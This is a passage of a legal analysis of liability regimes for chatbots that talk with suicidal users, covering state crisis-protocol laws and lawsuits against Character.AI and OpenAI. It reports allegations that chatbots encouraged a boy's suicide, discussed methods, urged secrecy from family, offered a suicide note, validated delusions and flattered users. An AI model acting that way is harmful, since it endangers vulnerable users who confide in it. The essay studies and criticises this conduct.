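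Kaufman would have imposed what he called a minimal duty on counselors who invite someone into an extensive counseling relationship and see that the person may be suicidal. They would have had to recognize the limits of their own competence and advise the person to get medical care, but in most cases they would not have had to reveal any confidences. He did not think this would threaten hotlines or well-meaning friends, whose help bore no real resemblance to the pastors' counseling. But he agreed that the parents should lose, because the pastors had repeatedly told Nally to see doctors.

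Kaufman has the better argument, because most of the harms that worried the majority would come from a duty to get people committed or to report them, not from a duty to tell them to see a doctor. The majority's best point, about causation, was a good reason to reject this claim but not to rule out a duty for every unlicensed counselor.

### Whether the same reasons protect an AI company

In these examples, the law tends to impose lighter duties on people who claim no expertise, take no money or have no control over the person they are helping. An AI company's position differs on all three points.

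A company's strongest defense is that a general-purpose assistant usually doesn't claim expertise. That defense hardly exists for a character that says it is a psychiatrist, and it is weaker if the company advertises how well its model supports people, as the church did with its counselors. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that more than 170 mental health experts had helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. A court could treat that as a claim of competence, but it shouldn't do so lightly, because companies would then have a reason not to consult experts or not to disclose that they had.

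In *Nally*, the court protected free help because liability might end it. That reason largely fails for a company that sells subscriptions, can buy insurance and can spread the cost over millions of users. Charging for help doesn't create a therapist's duties, since coaches charge too, but it removes the main argument for having no duties. The company could reply that most people use its free version, and that it might restrict what they can talk about if every conversation carried a risk of liability. That possibility is a reason to make the duty inexpensive to meet.

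The company can't take away Dale's gun or drive him to a hospital, and it may not know where he lives. In this it resembles the pastors, and *Nally* is a real obstacle to any duty to prevent his suicide. But the company has far more control over what its assistant says than a church has over what a pastor says in private, because it can test the replies in advance and change them for everyone at once. Its lack of control over the user is therefore no reason to excuse it from taking care over the replies.

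Some of the majority's other reasons are even weaker for chatbots. Religious freedom is irrelevant unless a church runs the chatbot. Nally had a psychiatrist and worried parents, but in the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who asked a chatbot for this kind of advice had told no one. A suggestion to get help could make more difference when nobody else knows.

A court that followed Kaufman would still have to decide how much advice is enough. Dale's assistant gave him a crisis line once, so the company could argue that it had met Kaufman's standard. But the assistant dropped the subject as soon as Dale said he was fine, while the pastors in *Nally* had brought up doctors several times in three weeks. A pastor who mentioned a phone number only once would have had a harder time persuading Kaufman that he had done his duty.

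## The view that disclosure and crisis rules are enough

By September 2026, twelve American states had imposed something like Justice Kaufman's minimal duty on companies that offer chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system. All twelve also require a crisis protocol that detects talk of suicide or self-harm and refers the user to help. People who think such rules are enough would keep chatbot counseling legal, subject to a minimum standard.

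### The case for a minimum standard

Many people who confide in chatbots say they can't reach or afford a professional, and they will probably keep doing so regardless of the law. If a ban covered general assistants, some of these people would lose the only help they have. The Washington State Legislature accepted part of this argument in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), finding that companion chatbots may offer benefits "such as accessible emotional support", as well as serious risks.

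Crisis rules also avoid the main weakness of licensing laws, which is that someone has to decide whether a conversation amounts to therapy. The duty begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The company doesn't have to predict violence or send the police to anyone's home. An official can test whether the company complies by opening an account and typing a few messages, before anyone has been hurt.

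The legislators behind these laws include Jefferson Moss in Utah, Steve Padilla in California and Kristen Gonzalez in New York. The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025) justifies New York's law by pointing to "vulnerable people of all ages looking for someone to talk to". Among scholars, Michael Geist comes close to this view because he prefers disclosure to police reporting.

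Companies also have reasons to like this approach. Google has helped write chatbot safety laws, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), and technology companies have pushed for wording that exempts some of their main products. A company may sincerely prefer clear rules that are cheap to follow over unpredictable lawsuits, but its involvement in writing the law is a good reason to read the exemptions closely.

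### Utah's HB 452

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452), which took effect on May 7, 2025, covers "mental health chatbots". A chatbot qualifies if its conversations resemble the confidential ones a person would have with a therapist and if its supplier claims, or "a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. The law excludes scripted meditation apps and tools that only match people with human therapists.

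Because the act refers to a reasonable person, a company can't escape it just by changing a label. A general assistant might qualify if enough people reasonably believe it can help them manage anxiety. It's unclear whether Dale's assistant qualifies. Some of his later messages resemble what a client would tell a therapist, but most of the conversation is about a résumé, and the act doesn't specify how much of a conversation has to resemble therapy.

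The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user first accesses it, when he returns after a week away, and whenever he asks. The supplier may advertise in the conversation if it labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship. It may not use what the user writes to choose the product or customize the ad, or to decide whether to show one, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. If a user mentioned that he wasn't sleeping, the supplier could not use that to choose an ad for sleeping pills.

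The supplier also may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information. Exceptions let it send health information to a care provider with the user's consent, to the user's health plan if the user asks, and to contractors the chatbot needs to work. These exceptions don't mention messages without health information. Read literally, the law would bar a start-up from passing such a message to the developer whose model it rents, though a court would presumably avoid that reading.

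HB 452 doesn't require the chatbot to do anything when a user is suicidal. Crisis response comes up only in the written safety policy, which is voluntary. A company that files a policy, follows it and documents how it built the chatbot has a defense if the state accuses it of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the licensing laws. The policy must describe fifteen procedures, including involving licensed therapists in development, responding in real time to acute risk of physical harm, and putting users' safety "over engagement metrics or profit".

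The company must also test whether the chatbot's output "poses no greater risk" to users than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding because a tester would need to know how often ordinary therapy harms people, and estimates vary widely. In practice, the state could accept something much weaker. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* notes that the company doesn't have to publish the policy, so users may never learn what it promised. The defense would not protect the company from an injured user's negligence suit. But the act gives users no right to sue, and the state can fine a company at most $2,500 per violation.

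### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship across several interactions and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends on what a system can do, not what its maker designed it for, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to reach some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts productivity tools only if they have no other use.

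Since January 2026, an operator has had to adopt a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm before letting it talk to anyone. The operator must publish the details of the protocol on its website and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or text service. It has to tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but it must always tell users it knows are minors and remind them every three hours to take a break.

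Dale's assistant appears to have met this standard by giving him a crisis line. The act requires nothing more once he answers that he is fine, and it requires nothing about Curtis Boyd. Some other states require more. Tobey and colleagues found that several of the twelve laws extend the protocol to violence against others.

A person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. He doesn't have to persuade a judge that the company owed him a duty, which is an advantage over a negligence claim. But he still has to prove causation. If a chatbot failed to show a suicidal man a hotline number, his family would need evidence that the number would have made a difference.

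The duties in SB 243 are "cumulative" to those in other laws, so a company that meets all of them can still be sued for negligence or product liability. In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's provisions for minors with a much stricter law, SB 1119. Eichen and Leong explain that from July 2027, operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. If a child faces a credible and imminent risk of suicide, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

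### New York, Washington, Oregon, Nebraska and Idaho

New York's law came first. Its crisis rule is in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), and its penalties are in the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025). The other four, all from 2026, are Washington's HB 2225, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026).

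| State | Systems covered | Trigger | Required response | Who enforces | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day | Nov. 5, 2025 |
| Washington | Human-like AI able to sustain a relationship | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer to crisis resources; take measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm | Consumer Protection Act | Set by that act | Jan. 1, 2027 |
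| Oregon | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Refer to 988 or, for users under 25, a youth line; intervene further if the user continues | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Jan. 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska | Public AI that primarily simulates human conversation | Prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to refer to crisis services | Attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator; actual damages | July 1, 2027 |
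| Idaho | Public AI that primarily simulates human conversation | Prompts about suicidal ideation | Make reasonable efforts to refer to crisis services | Attorney general | $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if greater | July 1, 2027 |

The laws that cover the most systems require the least. Nebraska's and Idaho's definitions would probably include Dale's assistant. New York's definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Oregon's has the same three elements. An assistant that never asks about feelings unprompted could fall outside both, even if many of its users are suicidal.

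Enforcement differs just as much. A penalty at the $500,000 cap might ruin a start-up but would hardly matter to OpenAI or Google. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* says that Washington's law lets people sue. However, the state's Consumer Protection Act compensates people only for injury to their business or property, which doesn't include personal injury. A user could perhaps recover a subscription fee, but the family of a user who died would need another kind of claim.

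### Clauses that reach into design

These 2026 laws all do more than require notices, at least for minors. Washington requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" and simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. Oregon's law covers rewards or affirmations meant for "maximizing the time during which the user engages" with the companion. Nebraska and Idaho have a narrower rule against giving points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals with the intent to encourage increased engagement", so a company could comply by making its rewards predictable.

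New York went furthest in a second law, which its governor signed on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers general assistants as well as companions. From January 1, 2027, it bars operators from offering minors features that generate "flattery or sycophancy" or that put user engagement ahead of safety guardrails. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

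One of its clauses could backfire. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop a companion chatbot from exploiting a teenager's old confessions, but it also seems to stop one from taking into account that a girl who sounds cheerful today wrote about killing herself yesterday.

None of these design clauses protects Dale, because he is 41. Complying with them also usually means changing how the developer trains the model.

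### Whether reminders protect users

A notice helps someone who would otherwise be deceived, such as a person who thinks a character on Character.AI is a real psychiatrist. Most people who open ChatGPT already know it is a program, so the question is whether reminding them changes anything.

There are reasons to doubt that disclosure is enough. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but when she tried it herself, she soon asked him to leave the room. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) also found, in 582 posts from a Reddit forum for Replika users, that some people felt the app had needs and emotions they had to look after. Forum posts can't show how common this is, but they do show that people can become dependent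 on something they know to be software.

In experiments by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024), AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but the same replies worked less well when people believed AI had written them. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine might therefore weaken an unhealthy attachment, or it might take some comfort away from a person who has nobody else. The experiments used brief exchanges, so they don't show what a reminder does hours into a conversation or months into a relationship.

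The timing of the reminders is also odd. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and then every three hours while the interaction continues. Someone like Dale, who writes for twenty minutes most nights, would never see the three-hour reminder.

### Whether a hotline number changes behavior

The most relevant experiment took place on Koko, a peer-support app. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) used software to identify users whose posts suggested a crisis and offered them crisis services. Only about a fifth said they were very likely to use them. The most common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Some randomly chosen users then went through a short automated exchange that responded to such reasons. Among those who answered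 a follow-up a few hours later, the exchange raised reported use of crisis services by 23%. The true effect could be smaller, because most users didn't answer the follow-up and the results were self-reported.

Publicity for a hotline can also have an effect. In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song whose title was the Lifeline's number at the time. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2021) estimated that calls rose by about 7% when the song was getting the most attention, and that there were 245 fewer suicides than expected. But the song tells the story of a suicidal man who calls and recovers, which is far more persuasive than a line of text under a chat window.

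Calling a crisis line seems to help. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that suicidal callers' intent to die fell during their calls, although the study had no comparison group. The difficulty is getting people to call. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its response to his parents' lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His death shows that repeated referrals can fail to get a user to safety, though a single case can't show how often referrals work.

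This evidence supports Oregon's version of the duty over the others. Oregon requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide how the companion provides "additional intervention" when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Even this requirement might not have helped Dale, because he changed the subject. A good protocol would have the assistant ask him what he meant about the insurance money before returning to his complaint.

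### What the compliance reports will contain

No company has yet had to file a report under these laws. California's first annual reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention are due from July 1, 2027. Oregon requires operators to post a report by the end of each year. The first figures may come from Washington, where from January 1, 2027 operators must publish how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. Washington operators could object that the law didn't require them to count referrals in 2026.

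These counts will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the second may have fewer users, less troubled users or a detector that misses most crises. The three laws don't require companies to report how many users they have, how many people followed the link or how often the system missed a crisis. California's bill originally required outside audits, but amendments replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to the California Legislature's analysis. SB 1119 brings back independent audits for chatbots that children may use.

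### Deployers and developers

The duties fall almost entirely on deployers. California, Oregon and Washington put them on the "operator" that makes the chatbot available to users, and Nebraska and Idaho expressly shield the developer when another company's service breaks the rules. This makes sense for notices, referrals and reports, which a deployer can handle itself.

Holding the deployer responsible makes less sense for the clauses about flattery and emotional dependence. A deployer can instruct a rented model not to flatter children, and can filter some of its replies, but can't retrain it. Utah's defense raises a similar problem, because the supplier has to document training data that the developer may refuse to reveal. Large deployers can demand this information and better model behavior in their contracts, but a company with a small wellness app in Nebraska has little leverage over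 a large laboratory. That company could still be liable if a model it didn't train tells a twelve-year-old, "I can't live without you."

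## The view that ordinary product liability should govern

If a car crashes because of a faulty brake pad, the injured driver can sue both the carmaker and the company that made the pad. Product liability law could treat a licensed language model similarly. Parents whose daughter was harmed by a wellness app could sue both the developer that trained the model and the small company that put it in the app.

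Some people think ordinary product liability law is enough. They argue that a company that offers a chatbot is a manufacturer, so it is already liable for an unsafe design and for failing to warn about dangers that users wouldn't see for themselves. On this view, a court would decide whether the assistant was safe enough for the ways people foreseeably use it. It would not have to decide whether Dale's conversations amounted to therapy or whether he had a special relationship with the company.

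The main claim is strict liability, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a defect in the product caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. Most plaintiffs add negligence claims, which depend on the company's conduct and can succeed even if a court decides that a chatbot is a service and not a product.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law represent many of the people suing OpenAI. Both set out to apply traditional product liability law to technology companies, according to their petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). But even they don't rely on it alone. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, also accuse OpenAI of effectively practicing psychotherapy without a license, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

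### California's two tests for a design defect

California's supreme court set out both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator on sloping ground. A design is defective if it fails either one.

Under the consumer expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Plaintiffs like this test because a jury can apply it without experts. One suit against OpenAI argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions". But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that a language model is too complicated for people to judge that way. This argument is stronger against a claim that an assistant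 let a conversation run too long than against a claim that it offered to help with a suicide note, because most people could judge the offer without an engineer.

The other test weighs risk against benefit. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. A jury considers how serious the danger was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what harm it would have done to the product or its users. Putting this burden on the company is unusual. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, while in California the feasibility of a safer design is only one of the factors.

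### A long conversation about suicide under the second test

Suppose a user brings up suicide several times in a week, the assistant carries on as before, and the user later dies. If his family sues over this design feature and persuades the jury that it contributed to his death, the company must then defend the design.

The danger is very serious. Any particular user is unlikely to face it, but a company with a billion users will see it often. OpenAI also wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission would help a family more if their relative died after OpenAI made it. The rest of the test depends on which safer design the family proposes.

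| Safer design | What supports it | What the company could say against it |
|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | It is cheap, and ChatGPT allegedly once refused such requests | It abandons someone who may have told nobody else |
| Keep talking, but ask directly about suicide and give no help with a plan | Crisis counselors also ask directly | The system would miss some users and question others needlessly |
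| Bring a human counselor into the chat | The user doesn't have to pick up a phone | It needs staff at all hours, and many users would refuse |
| Alert a person the user chose in advance | That person may be able to go to him | Few may sign up, and some would confide less |

Ending the conversation is the easiest design to build and may well be the worst for users. A family would do better to propose the second design, because it keeps most of the benefit the company would claim for its own design. The company could still dispute how well its software can detect suicidal users, but it would struggle to name any benefit of helping one of them plan a suicide.

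National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. Nobody can trace a chatbot's reply to a particular line of code, so it may be hard to say which part of the design was defective or what would have fixed it. The article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a model makes the choices it does.

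A plaintiff can argue that a model is defective without explaining why it chose a particular word. She can show that a version trained or instructed differently gives safer replies to the same messages, much as a drug company can show that a lower dose is safer without knowing exactly how the drug works. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering, so developers can evidently change such behavior. Engineers can also switch memory and session limits on or off, because both are ordinary software.

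### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. It recounts the allegations of Megan Garcia, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked to several characters, including one presented as a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to ones from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them.

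He quit his basketball team and spent more and more time alone. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took his phone away. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could "come home right now". It told him to do so, and moments later he shot himself.

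Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants argued mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue.

She treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect was in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. This distinction comes from older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a guide to wild mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability covers the physical book and not the information in it.

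The distinction between design and expression works well enough for some chatbot features. Age checks are design, and so is the animation that makes a character appear to be typing. The distinction works much less well for what a character tells a suicidal boy. Those words are expression, but nobody at the company wrote them, and the company's training made such words more likely. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) observes that courts now look at particular features instead of asking whether software in general is a product. That helps plaintiffs early in a case, but a jury may still have to decide how much of the harm came from the typing animation and how much from the messages.

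Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The company's motion to dismiss cited a long line of decisions that rejected suits over speech blamed for suicides and killings, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. But Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone and did not know this listener existed, while a chatbot answers one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. A court could call its replies speech and still hold the company liable for some of them, as the law already does with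 people who talk others into crimes.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, since the model was allegedly "invented and initially built at Google" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman's blog). If other courts agree, a developer could not escape liability just because another company's name is on the app.

No appeals court reviewed the order. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court never reached the merits. The order is one trial judge's view of what Garcia might have been able to prove, and it does not bind other judges.

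### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival claim, which lets a dead person's estate bring a claim he could have brought if he had lived.

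Raine, a high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety and then about wanting to die. His parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him not to let his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note.

The plaintiffs blame specific design choices. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, remembered personal details from earlier conversations, imitated human warmth, affirmed what he felt and kept inviting him to continue. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's rule in 2022 was to refuse questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content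 and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". According to the complaint, Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, the month he died.

The parents' account of these changes greatly helps their case, because it suggests that OpenAI had a different design and gave it up. It is a weaker argument that the old design was better. Many clinicians would prefer the 2024 instruction to "I can't answer that", so long as the model also refused to help with a plan and kept pressing the boy to tell someone. The rise in his use after February doesn't prove much either, since he might have written more anyway if his condition was getting worse.

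OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT". It pointed out that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI also relied on ChatGPT's referrals to help, on misuse, and on the limits its terms place on its liability.

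The misuse defense looks weak. A manufacturer must design for misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide, so it foresaw them. California courts have also long refused to let manufacturers disclaim strict liability to consumers for physical injuries.

The referrals are a better defense, though they may also help the parents. If ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times, it did so in response to signs that something was wrong, and OpenAI will have to explain why the conversation then continued much as before. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts matter most to causation. They don't excuse a defective design, because the law expects a manufacturer to take its users as it finds them.

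### The grouped cases and the federal murder-suicide suit

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together. The plaintiffs say they or their relatives suffered delusions, psychological harm or death. OpenAI supported the grouping, but Raine's parents opposed it. All twelve cases paused while the courts assigned a judge.

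Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that lawyers expected the group of about two dozen suits against OpenAI to grow to 50 or more. By December 1 it had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No judge appears to have decided in any of them whether OpenAI owed the plaintiffs a duty or whether ChatGPT was defective.

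A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it a "software-based service". California judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, and in 2023 one dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook seemed more like a service. But a service provider can still be negligent. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. If courts decide that ChatGPT is a service, the families would lose their strict liability claims, with their reversed burden of proof, but that shouldn't end their cases.

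One of the grouped suits concerns the death of Suzanne Adams, who had not been confiding in ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, whose responses allegedly supported his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first suit to blame a chatbot for a homicide.

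Adams was in roughly the position Curtis Boyd would be in if Dale attacked him. California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969, so her estate can argue that ChatGPT made her son dangerous, and it doesn't need to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn her. Boyd would have much less evidence for such a claim, because Dale's assistant never agreed that somebody should teach Boyd a lesson.

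Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He doubted that the mother's case would settle everything in the son's, since a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and the risk of violence to others may differ from the risk of suicide. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, accurately says on its website that the judge denied a motion to dismiss, but the motion was about which court should go first, so the ruling doesn't indicate whether the estate will win.

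### Proving that the chatbot caused the death

Causation will probably be the hardest part of these cases. A family has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, which normally means that the person would have lived without the defect. The family must also address the traditional rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation.

California has a softer version of that rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), its Court of Appeal held that someone who deliberately causes serious distress can be liable for a suicide that results. A defendant who was only careless isn't liable unless the carelessness left the victim unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. That exception doesn't fit *Raine* easily, because the complaint describes months of discussion and planning. It fits the cases about delusions better, since someone who has lost touch with reality is less able to choose.

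Plaintiffs have several ways around the rule. The most natural is to argue that suicide can't break the chain of causation when the risk of suicide is what made the design unsafe. If a psychiatric ward leaves a window unlocked and a patient jumps, the hospital can hardly claim that the jump was unexpected and solely his responsibility. A court might accept this argument for an assistant that had detected a user's suicidal thoughts, though OpenAI would answer that, unlike a hospital, it does not have custody of the people it serves.

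Others rely on criminal law. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Four of the grouped cases cite that statute, and Shamblin's parents also allege manslaughter, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. A court can presume that a defendant who breaks a safety law was negligent. It would also be odd to hold that suicide excuses someone who broke a law against encouraging suicide. But the statute requires deliberate aid or encouragement, and OpenAI's employees did not want anyone to die. A court would have to stretch the statute to find that a model had an intention and that the company shared it.

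None of this shows what the person would have done if he had talked to nobody, or to a better-designed assistant. Even the logs can't show that, though they record both sides of the conversation, often over months, and so give a family much more evidence than it usually has. Mathias Habib's father has a somewhat easier case than Raine's parents, because OpenAI will have a harder time pointing to another explanation. Mathias was 15 when he died in April 2026. According to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), he had no history of mental illness, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Still, some teenagers who die by suicide had shown no signs that anyone noticed.

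Plaintiffs in cases about drugs and chemicals often use statistics to fill this gap. Suppose that people exposed to a feature are r times as likely to die by suicide as similar people who aren't. The share of deaths in the exposed group that the feature caused is then roughly

(r − 1) / r

If the feature raises the risk by half, r is 1.5 and the share is one third. A family relying only on this figure would lose, because any particular death was probably not due to the feature. The share exceeds one half only when r is above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required statistical evidence of this kind to show that a drug had more than doubled the risk. Nobody appears to have estimated r for any feature of a chatbot. Estimating it would be hard because people who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. For now, families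 have to rely on the logs and experts who interpret them.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled some of these questions by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. The new law defines software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would fail under the directive. It also treats an AI developer as a manufacturer, and a company that supplies a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

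In Europe, a person can claim for death or injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosis could therefore be enough, but ordinary sadness or disappointment would not be. In the United States, someone who develops delusions but isn't physically hurt may find it difficult to recover any damages.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer stays liable for defects in updates that it controls.

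The directive makes proof easier too. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, causation or both when the claimant shows that they are likely. A company can rebut these presumptions. They should help claimants answer the argument that nobody can explain a model's replies, but a Spanish or Polish judge would still have to decide whether suicide breaks the chain of causation.

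The problem of information also arises in Europe, where the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's highest court had already ruled in 2021 that an Austrian newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer after a health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A company whose chatbot gave similar advice would surely cite that case. The claimant would reply that a newspaper prints a fixed text, while a chatbot is software that produces a new reply each time.

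### What lawsuits can and can't change

Product liability covers more of a company's conduct than most of the rules that states have passed for chatbots. A crisis protocol can add a phone number and leave the model unchanged. In a design claim, plaintiffs can challenge how the developer trained the model, what it tested and whether it ignored its own staff, and they can demand internal documents as evidence. Product liability also leaves companies free to find their own solutions, which is an advantage when nobody is sure which design works best.

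But nobody can sue until someone has been hurt. Product liability helps Dale in the fourth week only to the extent that fear of a lawsuit led the company to train his assistant better. It is also slow. Swift reported that the San Francisco litigation could last for years, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the first verdicts may concern a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose. People with smaller injuries will rarely sue. Someone who lost a year to an unhealthy attachment, or who left a marriage on bad advice, would probably spend more on experts than he could recover.

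State governments can partly fill that gap because they don't have to wait for a victim to hire a lawyer. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, counting Florida's suit from June, nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. Their juries could easily disagree, for example about whether an assistant was at fault for continuing a conversation about suicide or for ending it.

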